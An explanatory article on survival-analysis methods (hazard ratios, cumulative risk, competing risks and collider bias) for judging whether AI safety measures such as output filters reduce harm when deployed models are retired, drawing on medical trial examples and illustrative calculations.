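# Hazard ratios and cumulative risk when AI models are retired: measuring whether a safety measure reduces harm

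## What does it mean for a model's retirement to preempt a harm?

Survival analysis is the statistical study of how long it takes for an event to happen, such as a death, a relapse or a machine failure. Medical researchers developed much of it to compare treated and untreated patients, and the same methods apply to AI models in service. Suppose a company wants to know whether a safety measure, such as an output filter, a monitor that checks the model's actions or further training, reduces harm. It can compare the rates of harm among models still in service with and without the measure, which gives a hazard ratio, or it can compare the chances that harm has occurred by a given date, which are cumulative risks. These comparisons can disagree because a model often leaves service before any harm occurs.

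Suppose a provider sells access to one model to 2,000 companies and switches on a new filter for 1,000 of them. A year later, it finds that the model has leaked confidential data at fewer companies in the filtered group. But many companies in both groups stopped using the model before any leak, and more did so in the filtered group because the filter also blocked legitimate requests. The filter may have prevented leaks, or it may have driven away customers who would otherwise have had one, and the count of leaks alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Whether the filter reduced harm depends on what "reduce harm" means for a company that has stopped using the model. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades under the name of competing events.

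A deployment is one customer's use of one model. Retirement is the end of that use, which happens when the provider withdraws the model or the customer replaces it.

### Hazards and cumulative risks

The medical parallel is the example trial in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018). Researchers randomly assign patients with prostate cancer to estrogen therapy or a placebo, then record each month who dies of prostate cancer. Some patients die of cardiovascular disease first.

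In every such study, follow-up starts when the researchers assign the treatment, and everyone in the study must be free of the studied event at that moment. For the filter, follow-up starts on the day the provider decides whether a deployment gets it, even if the customer has already used the model for months. The time to first harm runs from that day to the first leak. The horizon is the date by which the study measures risk, which is 60 months after the start in the cancer example. It can't be later than the day the researchers stop collecting data.

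The risk set at any moment consists of the deployments in which a first harm could still happen, because they have had no harm and have not been retired. The hazard of harm is the rate of first harm within that set. More exactly, it is the probability that a deployment in the risk set at the start of a very short interval has its first harm during that interval, divided by the interval's length. Statisticians call this the cause-specific hazard because harm is one of several ways a deployment can leave the risk set.

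An example with 1,000 deployments shows the difference between hazard and cumulative risk. In the first month, 20 deployments have a first harm and another 80 retire without one, so the monthly hazard of harm is 20/1,000, or 0.02. The second month begins with the remaining 900 deployments in the risk set. If 18 of them have a first harm, the hazard is 18/900, again 0.02. The cumulative risk after two months is the share of the original 1,000 in which harm has occurred, which is 38/1,000, or 3.8%. A deployment that retired in the first month is left out of the denominator of every later hazard but stays in the denominator of the cumulative risk, where it counts as a deployment without harm.

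(With monthly counts there is a small choice of convention. Young and colleagues place the competing events before the event of interest within each month, so they would divide the first month's 20 harms by 920. The gap between the conventions closes as the intervals get shorter.)

### Competing events and censoring

Young and colleagues define a competing event as one after which the event of interest can no longer happen. A patient who dies of cardiovascular disease in month 14, for instance, cannot die of prostate cancer in month 30. Retirement is a competing event for harm because a deployment can produce no further leaks once the customer has stopped using the model.

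If the question is simply whether a deployment will have caused harm by the horizon, the provider knows that the answer is no for any deployment that retired without harm. Censoring, which is easy to confuse with retirement, is a loss of information. Suppose a patient in a prostate cancer study moves abroad in month 14 and stops answering letters. He may or may not die of the cancer by month 60, and the researchers will never find out. Similarly, a customer might keep using an AI model but switch off the logs that would show a leak.

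The same retirement is a censoring event if the question is how often the model would have leaked data had every customer kept it for the full year. If a deployment retired in March, nobody can observe what would have happened in April. Whether retirement counts as censoring therefore depends on the question, and an analyst who codes it one way or the other has chosen a question, perhaps without noticing.

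The parallel with the cancer trial is imperfect in one respect, because death from prostate cancer and death from heart disease each rule out the other, but a leak does not rule out retirement. After a leak, the customer may cancel the next day or carry on for another year. Young and colleagues call such settings semi-competing risks and give the example of a prostate cancer diagnosis, after which a patient can still die of something else. This makes little difference to a study of first harms, because follow-up of a deployment stops at its first harm.

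### What would have happened otherwise

Saying that a filter reduced harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the filter. For each deployment, let Y¹ = 1 if harm would occur by the horizon with the filter, and let Y⁰ = 1 if harm would occur by the horizon without it. The provider can observe only one of these outcomes for any given deployment, and the other is called the counterfactual outcome.

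Random assignment avoids this problem for the group as a whole. If chance alone decides which deployments receive the filter, the two groups are alike on average in everything else at the start of follow-up, including the customers' line of business, the sensitivity of their data and their plans to switch models. The frequency of harm in the unfiltered group then estimates how often harm would have occurred in the filtered group without the filter. The average effect of the filter on risk is the probability that Y¹ = 1 minus the probability that Y⁰ = 1.

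Retirement preempts a harm when the deployment would have caused that harm had it stayed in service. Many retired deployments would never have leaked anything, so retiring them preempted nothing. We cannot tell from the trial which retirements preempted a leak. The provider's random assignment of the filter does not directly help, because nobody randomised the retirements. Customers with unusually sensitive data may also move to a newer model unusually quickly, in which case the remaining deployments are a poor guide to what the retired ones would have done.

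### How providers retire models

Unlike heart disease, model retirement usually follows a timetable. OpenAI classifies its models as active, deprecated (the company has announced the retirement, but the model still works) or shutdown. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* adds a legacy stage between active and deprecated, for models that no longer receive updates. Requests to an Anthropic model fail after its retirement date. Google Cloud has said that it announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and closes the old model to new users one month before it retires.

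Notice periods vary a lot. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants and image models, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how software developers respond to retirements, Google publishes "earliest" shutdown dates for its generally available Gemini models and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews.

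Actual notice periods have been shorter than these figures suggest. In October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half of its stated minimum for generally available models. Google gave eleven days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It announced the deprecation of Gemini 3.7 Flash in its release notes on the same day that it began redirecting requests to a newer model. When requests are redirected this way, the customer's software keeps running, but the old model's deployment has ended.

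The table gives the service lives of some well-known models. For the GPT and Claude models, the start date is taken from the model's identifier and can differ from the public release date by some days.

| Model | Provider | Start | Notice | End | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | OpenAI | Aug 6, 2024 | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Anthropic | Mar 7, 2024 | Feb 19, 2026 | Apr 20, 2026 | 25 months |
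| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Aug 7, 2025 | Jun 11, 2026 | Dec 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | Feb 5, 2025 | Feb 18, 2026 | Jun 1, 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Sep 29, 2025 | Sep 30, 2026 | Nov 30, 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Aug 5, 2025 | Jun 5, 2026 | Aug 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google | Nov 18, 2025 | Feb 26, 2026 | Mar 9, 2026 | under 4 months |
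| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | Aug 13, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 | 8 weeks |

Even a company's flagship model can be retired quickly. Google released Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on October 13, 2026, and by December 1 had announced that all requests to it would go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, nine weeks after its release (Releasebot, *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*). Short service periods already cause problems for scientists. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 172 biomedical papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was in service from June 2024 to October 2025. A third of them appeared after Anthropic had retired the model. A two-year safety study would face the same problem, since few of the models in the table lasted that long.

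A model can have more than one retirement date. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice, but left it available to software developers until January 2027. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has listed GPT-5 there until February 6, 2027, eight weeks after OpenAI's own date. Retirement dates can also change. A September 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* postpones the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from October 2026 to March 2027. Two customers can therefore lose the same model months apart, which is a reason to track deployments rather than models.

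Some customers stop using a model before the provider's shutdown date. Kim searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced a retired model and estimated that developers made 82% of them after that date. This suggests that most deployments end because the provider shuts the model down, but the figure is probably too high. Kim left out changes made more than 30 days before the provider's announcement, so the estimate misses customers who had moved early to something better. Some of the late changes were also in projects that nobody was actively using.

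A provider may retire a model because it expects the model to cause harm, which complicates measuring whether a safety measure works. OpenAI's notice periods apply unless safety or compliance concerns require faster retirement. Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model on an emergency basis if it turns out to have security or compliance problems. When providers use these powers, the models most likely to cause harm leave service early, so a low count of harms may be due more to the withdrawals than to any filter.

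### The running example

In a version of the filter trial simplified for calculation, a provider randomly assigns each deployment to have a safety measure (A = 1) or not (A = 0). Follow-up starts on the day of assignment and ends at the first harm, at retirement or at the horizon, whichever comes first. There is no censoring because the provider sees every harm and retirement before the horizon.

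Within the risk set, harm has a constant monthly hazard λ and retirement has a constant monthly hazard μ. The subscript 1 marks deployments with the measure, and 0 marks deployments without it. The hazard ratio for harm is λ₁/λ₀. For example, if λ₀ is 0.02 and λ₁ is 0.01, the ratio is 0.5, and the measure has halved the hazard of harm. All values in the example are illustrative.

If μ is constant, a deployment lasts 1/μ months on average, so a value of 0.08 per month gives a service life of 12.5 months, close to that of Claude Opus 4.1. The assumption is crude in other ways. It spreads retirements out from the first day, whereas a real shutdown ends all remaining deployments on a platform at once, on a date that customers have usually known for weeks. The example also treats all deployments within a group as alike, although real customers differ.

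Assuming constant hazards keeps the hazard ratio the same in every month, so changes in the hazards over time can't explain a disagreement between that ratio and the comparison of cumulative risks. The example doesn't specify whether the safety measure affects retirement as well as harm. A filter that refuses too many legitimate requests may cause customers to leave early, making μ₁ larger than μ₀. A filter that reassures a bank's compliance department may keep the bank on the old model for longer, making μ₁ smaller than μ₀.

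## How can a measure halve the hazard of harm and still raise the risk?

A safety measure can make a model less likely to cause harm in any given month and also lead customers to keep the model longer. If the extra months add more risk than the lower hazard removes, more deployments end up causing harm than without the measure. A short formula gives the extra time in service needed for the risk to rise.

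### From two hazards to a cumulative risk

During a very short interval of length du, a share (λ + μ)du of the risk set leaves it, either through a first harm or through retirement. If both hazards are constant, the probability that a deployment is still in the risk set at time u is therefore exp(−(λ + μ)u). For its first harm to come just after u, the deployment has to last until u and then cause harm, and the probability of both is exp(−(λ + μ)u) × λdu. Adding up these probabilities from the start of follow-up to time t gives the cumulative risk:

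risk by t = λ/(λ + μ) × [1 − exp(−(λ + μ)t)]

The same reasoning works when the hazards change over time. The exponent then contains the total of both hazards accumulated up to u, which an analyst usually has to calculate by computer.

Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, suggest thinking of the process as two random draws. The first determines when the deployment leaves the risk set, which happens at the combined rate λ + μ. The second determines whether it leaves through harm, with probability λ/(λ + μ), or through retirement. In the formula, the square bracket is the probability that the deployment has left by time t, and the fraction is the probability that it left through harm. As t grows, the bracket approaches 1, so the fraction alone is the probability that the deployment ever causes harm, which is its lifetime risk.

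(For the 1,000 deployments followed for two months earlier, with λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.08, the formula gives a risk of 3.6% instead of 3.8%. The monthly count treats every deployment present on the first of the month as at risk for the whole month, while in the formula the risk set shrinks continuously.)

Three cases show what the formula implies. In all of them, deployments without the measure have a monthly hazard of 0.04 for harm and 0.10 for retirement. The values are illustrative, with harm made common so that the differences are easy to see.

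| | Hazard of harm (λ) | Hazard of retirement (μ) | Hazard ratio for harm | Risk at 12 months | Risk at 36 months | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the measure | 0.04 | 0.10 | – | 23.2% | 28.4% | 28.6% |
| Case A: the measure prolongs service | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 18.5% | 35.6% | 44.4% |
| Case B: the measure only hastens retirement | 0.04 | 0.30 | 1 | 11.6% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
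| Case C: the measure leaves retirement alone | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 12.7% | 16.4% | 16.7% |

### Case A: the measure prolongs service

Suppose the filter halves the hazard of a leak, and customers trust the filtered model enough that their hazard of retiring it falls to a quarter of what it would be without the filter. A 12-month trial would find the risk of a leak a fifth lower with the filter, but a 36-month trial would find it a quarter higher. The two risk curves cross at about 21 months, though the hazard ratio for leaks is 0.5 throughout.

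A filter can halve the hazard and still raise the risk because deployments with the filter spend longer at risk of a first harm. *Average Cause-Specific Hazard* (Nabi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the average hazard of an event as its cumulative risk divided by the mean time that people spend free of any event, up to the horizon. Cumulative risk is therefore the average hazard multiplied by the mean time at risk. Over 36 months, a deployment spends an average of 7.1 months at risk without the filter and 17.8 months with it. Half the hazard over 2.5 times the exposure gives about 1.26 times the risk. Over the first 12 months, the means are 5.8 and 9.3 months, so exposure is only 1.6 times as long and the risk is still lower with the filter. The cumulative risk curves cross when mean exposure with the filter is exactly double that without it.

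The general condition for a higher lifetime risk comes from comparing the two fractions. Lifetime risk is higher with the measure when

λ₁/(λ₁ + μ₁) > λ₀/(λ₀ + μ₀)

Multiplying out and cancelling the common term leaves λ₁μ₀ > λ₀μ₁, which is the same as

μ₁/μ₀ < λ₁/λ₀

Lifetime risk rises whenever the ratio of the retirement hazards is below the hazard ratio for harm. In Case A, the retirement ratio is 0.25 and the harm ratio is 0.5. If retirement were the only way for a deployment to end, the filter would raise the mean service life from 10 months to 40, which would more than offset the halved hazard of harm. If the filter had only doubled the service life, the lifetime risk would have been the same with and without it.

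If the measure lowers the hazard of harm but meets this condition, the risk curves must cross. Very early in follow-up, almost no models have retired, so the ratio of the risks starts equal to the hazard ratio, which is below 1, and it ends above 1.

This can happen with much smaller effects than those in Case A. Allignol and colleagues started from the placebo group of a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in 1,255 diabetic patients on dialysis. The event of interest was cardiac death, stroke or heart attack, and death from other causes was the competing event. In one scenario, they made the competing event more frequent and the event of interest less frequent, then simulated 1,000 trials of a treatment that lowered the hazard of the event of interest by about 10% and the competing hazard by about 26%. The risk of the event of interest was slightly lower with treatment at first, but higher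 later. The early advantage hardly showed on a graph, so an investigator looking only at the risk curves might well conclude that a protective treatment did harm.

For AI models, the provider's shutdown date also matters, because shutdown ends every remaining deployment and the cumulative risks stop rising. If the provider in Case A shut the model down after 16 months, the service life of GPT-5, the final risks would be 25.5% without the filter and 22.8% with it. After 29 months, the service life of that version of GPT-4o, they would be 28.1% without the filter and 32.4% with it. Both calculations assume that every deployment began on the model's first day. Most of the models in the earlier table of service lives lasted less than 21 months, so a model would often be shut down before a reversal as late as the one in Case A. Such a reversal is a greater concern for models that providers keep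 available for years.

### Case B: the measure only hastens retirement

Now suppose the filter doesn't prevent any leaks but blocks so many legitimate requests that customers leave three times as fast. The hazard ratio for harm is exactly 1, but the 12-month risk falls by half, from 23.2% to 11.6%, because the average deployment is at risk for 2.9 months instead of 5.8.

Fewer of the original deployments ever leak data through this model, so in that sense the fall is real. But a provider would be wrong to credit the filter with catching leaks, and the risk would rise again if the provider fixed the overblocking and customers stayed.

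*A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2026) gives the medical example of a hypothetical cancer therapy that does nothing against the cancer but increases deaths from cardiovascular disease. Fewer patients then live long enough to die of cancer, so the probability of a cancer death goes down.

The prostate cancer trial that Young and colleagues analysed may be a real example. Of the 125 patients on high-dose estrogen, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes. Of the 127 on placebo, 35 died of prostate cancer and 54 of other causes. Young and colleagues estimated that estrogen multiplied the five-year risk of dying of prostate cancer by 0.76 and the risk of dying of other causes by 1.28. The overall risk of death was about the same in the two groups for most of the follow-up. The trial was small, and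 the 95% confidence intervals for both ratios (0.47 to 1.24 and 0.97 to 1.61) include 1, so the data are also compatible with estrogen having no effect on either risk. Still, anyone who saw only the prostate cancer deaths would have had no reason to suspect that other deaths might explain the apparent benefit.

A filter can also prevent leaks and drive customers away at the same time. Each effect lowers the cumulative risk, so together they must lower it too.

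### Case C: the measure leaves retirement alone

In Case C, the filter halves the hazard of harm and customers retire the model at the same rate as before. Allignol and colleagues give the medical example of implantable defibrillators, which lower the hazard of sudden cardiac death but do not affect the hazard of death from other causes. When the competing hazard is the same in both groups, a lower hazard of harm means a lower cumulative risk at every horizon.

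The 12-month risks are 12.7% with the filter and 23.2% without it, so the risk ratio is 0.55, still slightly above the hazard ratio of 0.5. The two ratios differ because harms are common. A deployment that the filter saves from a leak in March stays at risk and may leak in September, so some of the prevented harms are only postponed. Over a lifetime the risk ratio rises to 0.58. Retirement doesn't explain the 12-month gap, because without any retirement the 12-month risk ratio would be 0.56.

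When harm is rare and retirement is equal, very few deployments leave the risk set because of harm, so the hazard ratio and the ratio of cumulative risks are nearly the same. With hazards of harm of 0.004 and 0.002, a tenth of those in Case C, the hazard ratio is 0.5. The 12-month risks are 2.7% and 1.4%, and their ratio is 0.505. It therefore makes almost no practical difference which ratio a provider reports in such cases.

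The hazard ratio can be a poor guide to the change in risk even when harm is rare, as serious harms from any one deployment usually are. With the same low hazards of harm and the retirement hazards of Case A, the 36-month risk is 3.8% without the measure and 4.6% with it, and the risk curves cross at about 24 months. When harm is rare, the ratio of cumulative risks is approximately the hazard ratio multiplied by the ratio of mean times in service. A provider can estimate the mean times from its billing records long before enough harms have occurred to compare the risks directly. If the mean times are about the same with and without the measure, the hazard ratio is a good guide to the change in risk.

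The provider should compare time in service or the retirement hazard, not just the number of retirements. In Case C the share of deployments that retire without harm within 12 months rises from 58.1% to 63.6%, although no customer is more inclined to leave. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, show the same effect with an imaginary three-arm trial in which lung cancer deaths compete with all other deaths. One treatment halves the hazard of dying of lung cancer and leaves the hazard of other deaths unchanged, and more patients die of other causes. Another lowers the lung cancer hazard by 40% and the hazard of other deaths by 20%, but the share who eventually die of other causes still rises from a third to 40%, because patients who escape lung cancer live long enough to die of something else. So a provider that finds more retirements among its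 filtered deployments can't yet conclude that the filter annoys customers.

### Three hazards and two risks

Statisticians use several other names for these quantities, and the names vary by author. Young and colleagues distinguish three hazards and two risks. The table restates their definitions for deployments and gives each quantity's value at 12 months without the measure.

| Quantity | Other names | Meaning for deployments | Value at 12 months |
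|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative risk | Subdistribution function, cause-specific cumulative incidence, crude risk | Probability that harm occurs by the horizon, with retirement happening as it does | 23.2% |
| Net risk | Marginal cumulative incidence | Probability that harm would occur by the horizon if retirement were prevented | 38.1%* |
| Cause-specific hazard | Hazard conditioned on competing events | Rate of first harm among deployments neither harmed nor retired so far | 0.040 per month |
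| Marginal hazard | Hazard under elimination of competing events | Rate of first harm among deployments not yet harmed, if retirement were prevented | 0.040 per month* |
| Subdistribution hazard | Hazard without elimination of competing events | Rate of first harm among all deployments not yet harmed, including retired ones | 0.0097 per month |

\* These values assume that retired deployments would have gone on to cause harm at the same rate as those that stayed. The trial's data can't confirm this.

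Analysts often calculate a net risk without meaning to. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the usual tool for drawing survival curves, assumes that people who drop out of a study would have fared like those who remained. If an analyst enters retirements as dropouts, the estimator treats the retired deployments as though they could still leak data, so the result is higher than the cumulative risk. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 recent studies from leading medical journals, all in patients likely to face competing events, and found Kaplan–Meier estimates of this kind in 24.

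### Why the subdistribution hazard keeps retired deployments

Unlike the other entries in the table, the subdistribution hazard has a risk set that includes deployments that can no longer cause harm. The idea comes from Fine and Gray (1999), in *A Proportional Hazards Model for the Subdistribution of a Competing Risk*. They objected that the cause-specific hazard doesn't translate directly into the probability of the event. They wanted a hazard that did, so that a regression model could estimate how a treatment changes the cumulative risk without a separate model for the competing event.

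In the earlier example of 1,000 deployments, 20 had a first harm and 80 were retired in the first month, and the cause-specific hazard for the second month was 18/900. The subdistribution hazard adds the 80 retired deployments back into the denominator, which gives 18/980, or about 0.018. The probability of no harm in either month is 980/1,000 × 962/980 = 962/1,000, so the risk is 3.8%, exactly the share of the original deployments in which harm occurred. The same calculation with the cause-specific hazards gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or just under 4%, which is the net risk under the Kaplan–Meier assumption.

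The cumulative risk counts a retired deployment as one that will never cause a first harm. A hazard can reproduce that risk by itself only if it counts retired deployments the same way. Koller and colleagues call such cases placeholders.

Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, show that the subdistribution hazard equals the cause-specific hazard multiplied by a "reduction factor". This factor is the share of the subdistribution risk set that has not yet had the competing event. It is 1 at the start of follow-up, when the two hazards are equal, and falls as units retire.

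In Case A, the factor falls much faster without the filter. After 12 months, 24% of the unfiltered deployments that have caused no harm are still in service, compared with 72% of the filtered ones. The subdistribution hazard ratio is therefore 0.5 × 0.72/0.24, or about 1.5, while the cause-specific hazard ratio is still 0.5. The subdistribution hazard ratio starts at 0.5, passes 1 at about eight months and reaches 17 at 36 months, when hardly any unfiltered deployments are still in service.

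Fine and Gray's regression model assumes that this ratio is constant. Putter and colleagues explain that it typically can't be constant if the cause-specific ratio is constant, unless the two ratios are equal. Software will still fit the model to Case A, but the single ratio it returns is an average that depends on how long the trial ran. Nabi and colleagues add that a single ratio doesn't show how large the risk is in either group, which matters when deciding whether a difference is worth acting on.

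Hazard ratios and the risk ratio differed widely in a large Danish study. *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology* (Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock, 2026) compares 156,245 patients who had had a blood clot in a vein with 468,740 people of the same age and sex from the general population. It follows them for ten years for heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death, and treats other deaths as competing events. The clot patients had cardiovascular events at about twice the rate of the comparison group (cause-specific hazard ratio 2.09), but they died of other causes at more than three times the rate (3.35), so relatively few of them lived long enough to have a cardiovascular event. The subdistribution hazard ratio was 1.48, and the ten-year risks were 23.5% and 20.2%, a ratio of only 1.16.

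The ratio of 1.48 is a poor summary. If it had held throughout the ten years, a risk of 20.2% in the general population would have meant about 28% among the clot patients, well above the 23.5% the researchers found.

The subdistribution hazard is also awkward for forecasts made from a later date. A customer who has used a model for a year may ask how likely a leak is in the next 12 months. Deployments that retired during the first year are irrelevant to that question, but they are still in the subdistribution risk set. Putter and colleagues recommend the cause-specific hazards for such forecasts because they describe only the units still in service. In the running example without the measure, a customer still in the risk set after a year again faces a 12-month risk of 23.2%, because the hazards are constant.

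## Is a hazard ratio a causal effect?

In Cases A to C, all deployments within a group have the same hazard of harm, so a hazard ratio of 0.5 means that the measure halves the hazard for each of them. But among real customers, a hospital has more to leak than a florist and may also react differently to a filter. When deployments differ in these ways, the hazard ratio can fall to 0.5 even if the measure makes no deployment less likely to leak and the trial is perfectly randomised. Statisticians disagree about whether to call such a ratio a causal effect.

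### How the groups stop being alike

Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, on the first day. The hazards that day cover every deployment in the trial, so their ratio is a fair comparison. The hazards in month 6 cover only the deployments still in the risk set, and the measure may have affected which deployments remain. If the filter has mostly prevented leaks at hospitals, the filtered group will have more hospitals left than the unfiltered group. A difference between the two hazards in month 6 may then come from the filter's effect that month, from the difference in which deployments remain, or from both.

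Miguel Hernán, a Harvard epidemiologist and one of Young's co-authors, made this argument widely known in a 2010 commentary, *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios*. In his example, a trial of hormone therapy in about 16,600 women, the hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.81 in the first year and about 0.70 after six years. Hernán pointed out that the therapy could have been harmful throughout, even though the later ratio suggests protection. If it caused early heart disease in the most susceptible women, those still at risk in the treated group would be unusually robust.

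Most trials estimate the hazard ratio with the Cox model, a regression model that usually assumes the ratio is the same at all times. Aalen, Cook and Røysland argued in 2015 that the ratio lacks a causal interpretation even when this assumption is true. In *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios* (2018, revised 2020), Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen argued that if the ratio in a trial becomes 1 after some time, this doesn't show that the treatment has stopped working, although that is the obvious reading.

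### The same argument as a diagram

A causal diagram has a letter for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. Young and colleagues use such a diagram to show where the problem comes from. A is the measure, Yₖ records whether harm has occurred by month k, and Yₖ₊₁ records the same a month later. U is something nobody measured that affects harm in both months, such as how sensitive the customer's data are. Because chance alone decides who gets the measure, no arrow connects U and A. The troublesome path is

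A → Yₖ ← U → Yₖ₊₁

Two arrows point into Yₖ, so it is a collider. A path through a collider creates no association between its ends unless the analyst conditions on the collider. In the full trial, therefore, whether a deployment has the filter is independent of its data.

The hazard, however, is calculated only from deployments with no harm so far, which is called conditioning on Yₖ. Suppose that unfiltered deployments with sensitive data usually leak early and that filtered ones rarely do. Among the deployments that haven't leaked by month k, an unfiltered one probably has data that isn't sensitive, while a filtered one may have either kind. Among these deployments, the filter is therefore associated with the sensitivity of the data, which affects next month's harm. This links A and Yₖ₊₁ through a path that isn't an effect of A on harm in month k + 1.

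The cause-specific hazard also leaves out retired deployments. If Dₖ records retirement by month k, and both the measure and the sensitivity of the data affect retirement, there is another path of the same kind:

A → Dₖ ← U → Yₖ₊₁

A comparison of cumulative risks opens neither path, because it keeps every deployment in the denominator whatever happens to it later.

### A constant effect that seems to fade

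*How to interpret hazard ratios* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) gives an example with no competing events. Half the patients in an imaginary trial carry an undiscovered genetic risk factor. Without treatment, carriers die at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time and the others at 0.1. Treatment halves both rates, to 0.25 and 0.05, so the hazard ratio is 0.5 in each group at all times.

The researchers can see the two trial groups but not the halves. The table shows what happens to the overall ratio, calculated from Bartlett and colleagues' formulas.

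| Time | Carriers among untreated survivors | Carriers among treated survivors | Overall hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 31% | 40% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 12% | 27% | 0.70 |
| 7 | 6% | 20% | 0.73 |
| 20 | under 1% | 2% | 0.54 |

Carriers die faster in both groups, but treatment keeps more of them alive. By time 5, the share of carriers is more than twice as high among treated survivors as among untreated survivors, which raises the treated group's average death rate and makes the treatment look weaker. Once almost all the carriers in both groups have died, the hazard ratio returns to 0.5. An analyst who saw only the first seven units of time might wrongly conclude that the benefit wears off, even though the treatment's effect on each individual stayed the same.

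The warning from Martinussen and colleagues follows from the same numbers. If the treatment stopped working at time 5, the treated group's larger share of carriers would raise the hazard ratio to about 1.4. A ratio of 1 after time 5 would therefore mean that the treatment was still helping.

Post, van den Heuvel and Putter (2022), in *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized*, let individuals differ both in their underlying hazard and in how much the treatment changes it. They find that a given observed hazard ratio is compatible with any value of the causal one. Ruling values out requires assumptions about these hidden differences, and the trial can't test those assumptions.

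### Selective retirement

In the genetic example, the treatment affected the hazard of death, but when deployments can also be retired, the hazard ratio can change even if the safety measure has no effect on the hazard of harm.

Suppose half the deployments handle sensitive records and have a monthly harm hazard of 0.08, while the other half have a hazard of 0.01. The filter changes neither hazard. Without the filter, every deployment has a monthly retirement hazard of 0.05. With it, the retirement hazard rises to 0.30 for deployments that handle sensitive records, because the filter keeps blocking their customers' documents. It stays at 0.05 for the other deployments, whose customers hardly notice the filter. These values are again illustrative. The table covers 1,000 deployments in each group.

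| Month | Risky deployments at risk, no filter | Risky deployments at risk, filter | Harm hazard, no filter | Harm hazard, filter | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 339 | 160 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 229 | 51 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 105 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.011 | 0.37 |
| 36 | 5 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.66 |

Both groups have the same number of safe deployments in the risk set throughout, for example 349 at month 6. The filtered group's hazard falls faster only because its risky customers have left. By month 6 the cause-specific hazard ratio is 0.50, the same as in Cases A and C, where the measure halved the hazard for every deployment. A provider who saw only that month's ratio couldn't tell these situations apart.

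The cumulative risk at 12 months also falls, from 28.6% to 14.7%, because many risky customers leave before they have a leak. As in Case B, the fall is real, but the filter hasn't caught any leaks. If no deployments had been retired, 36.5% would have leaked within the year in each group.

The distortion can also go the other way. If the filter mainly annoys customers with nothing sensitive to protect, the safe half might retire at 0.30 and the risky half at 0.05. The hazard ratio at month 6 is then 1.65, so the filter appears to raise the hazard of a leak by 65% even though it causes no leaks.

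A provider that knew which deployments handled sensitive records could estimate the hazard ratio separately for those that did and those that didn't, and would find a ratio of 1 in each half. But this only works for characteristics that someone recorded at the start, and unrecorded ones may affect both leaks and retirement.

### The case for calling it causal

Defenders of the hazard ratio accept this arithmetic. *What If*, a textbook on causal inference by Hernán and James Robins, defines a treatment's effect on a population as any comparison of the same functional applied to two distributions of outcomes, one if everyone had the treatment and one if no one did. A functional is a rule that turns a whole distribution into one number, as the median does. Bartlett and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 paper by Fay and Li, argue that the hazard ratio meets this definition.

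Imagine giving the treatment to the entire trial population and recording when each person dies, then going back and giving it to nobody. Each scenario produces a distribution of survival times. The hazard at time t is

h(t) = f(t)/S(t)

where S(t) is the share of the original population still alive at t, and f(t) is the rate at which members of that population die at t. Both come from the distribution, so the hazard is a functional of it. Dividing the hazard in the one scenario by the hazard in the other gives a contrast of two functionals. The random assignment lets the trial estimate both. *Revisiting Hazard Ratios* contains a formal proof that the ratio at each time is a population causal effect in this sense.

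If the ratio is the same at all times, there is an even simpler argument. The survival probabilities then satisfy

S₁(t) = S₀(t)^HR

If the hazard ratio is 0.5, for example, and 64% survive without treatment, then 80% survive with it, since 0.8 is the square root of 0.64. The ratio can be calculated from two survival probabilities for everyone in the trial, and nobody disputes that comparing those probabilities gives a causal effect.

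Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025), in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, extend this to ratios that vary. The survival curve and the hazards over the whole follow-up determine each other, so they argue that if the treatment caused the difference between two survival curves, it also caused the difference between the hazards. They prefer the term collider "effect" to "bias", because a treatment that works should keep frail patients alive. But they agree that the hazard at any one moment mixes what the treatment is doing now with what it did earlier.

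Bartlett and colleagues have since softened their claim. The version they published in October 2026, *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, leaves out the formal argument and calls the ratio a "causal population-level measure". In both versions, they reject the common reading that treatment multiplies each patient's hazard by the ratio and say comparisons of risk may be preferable.

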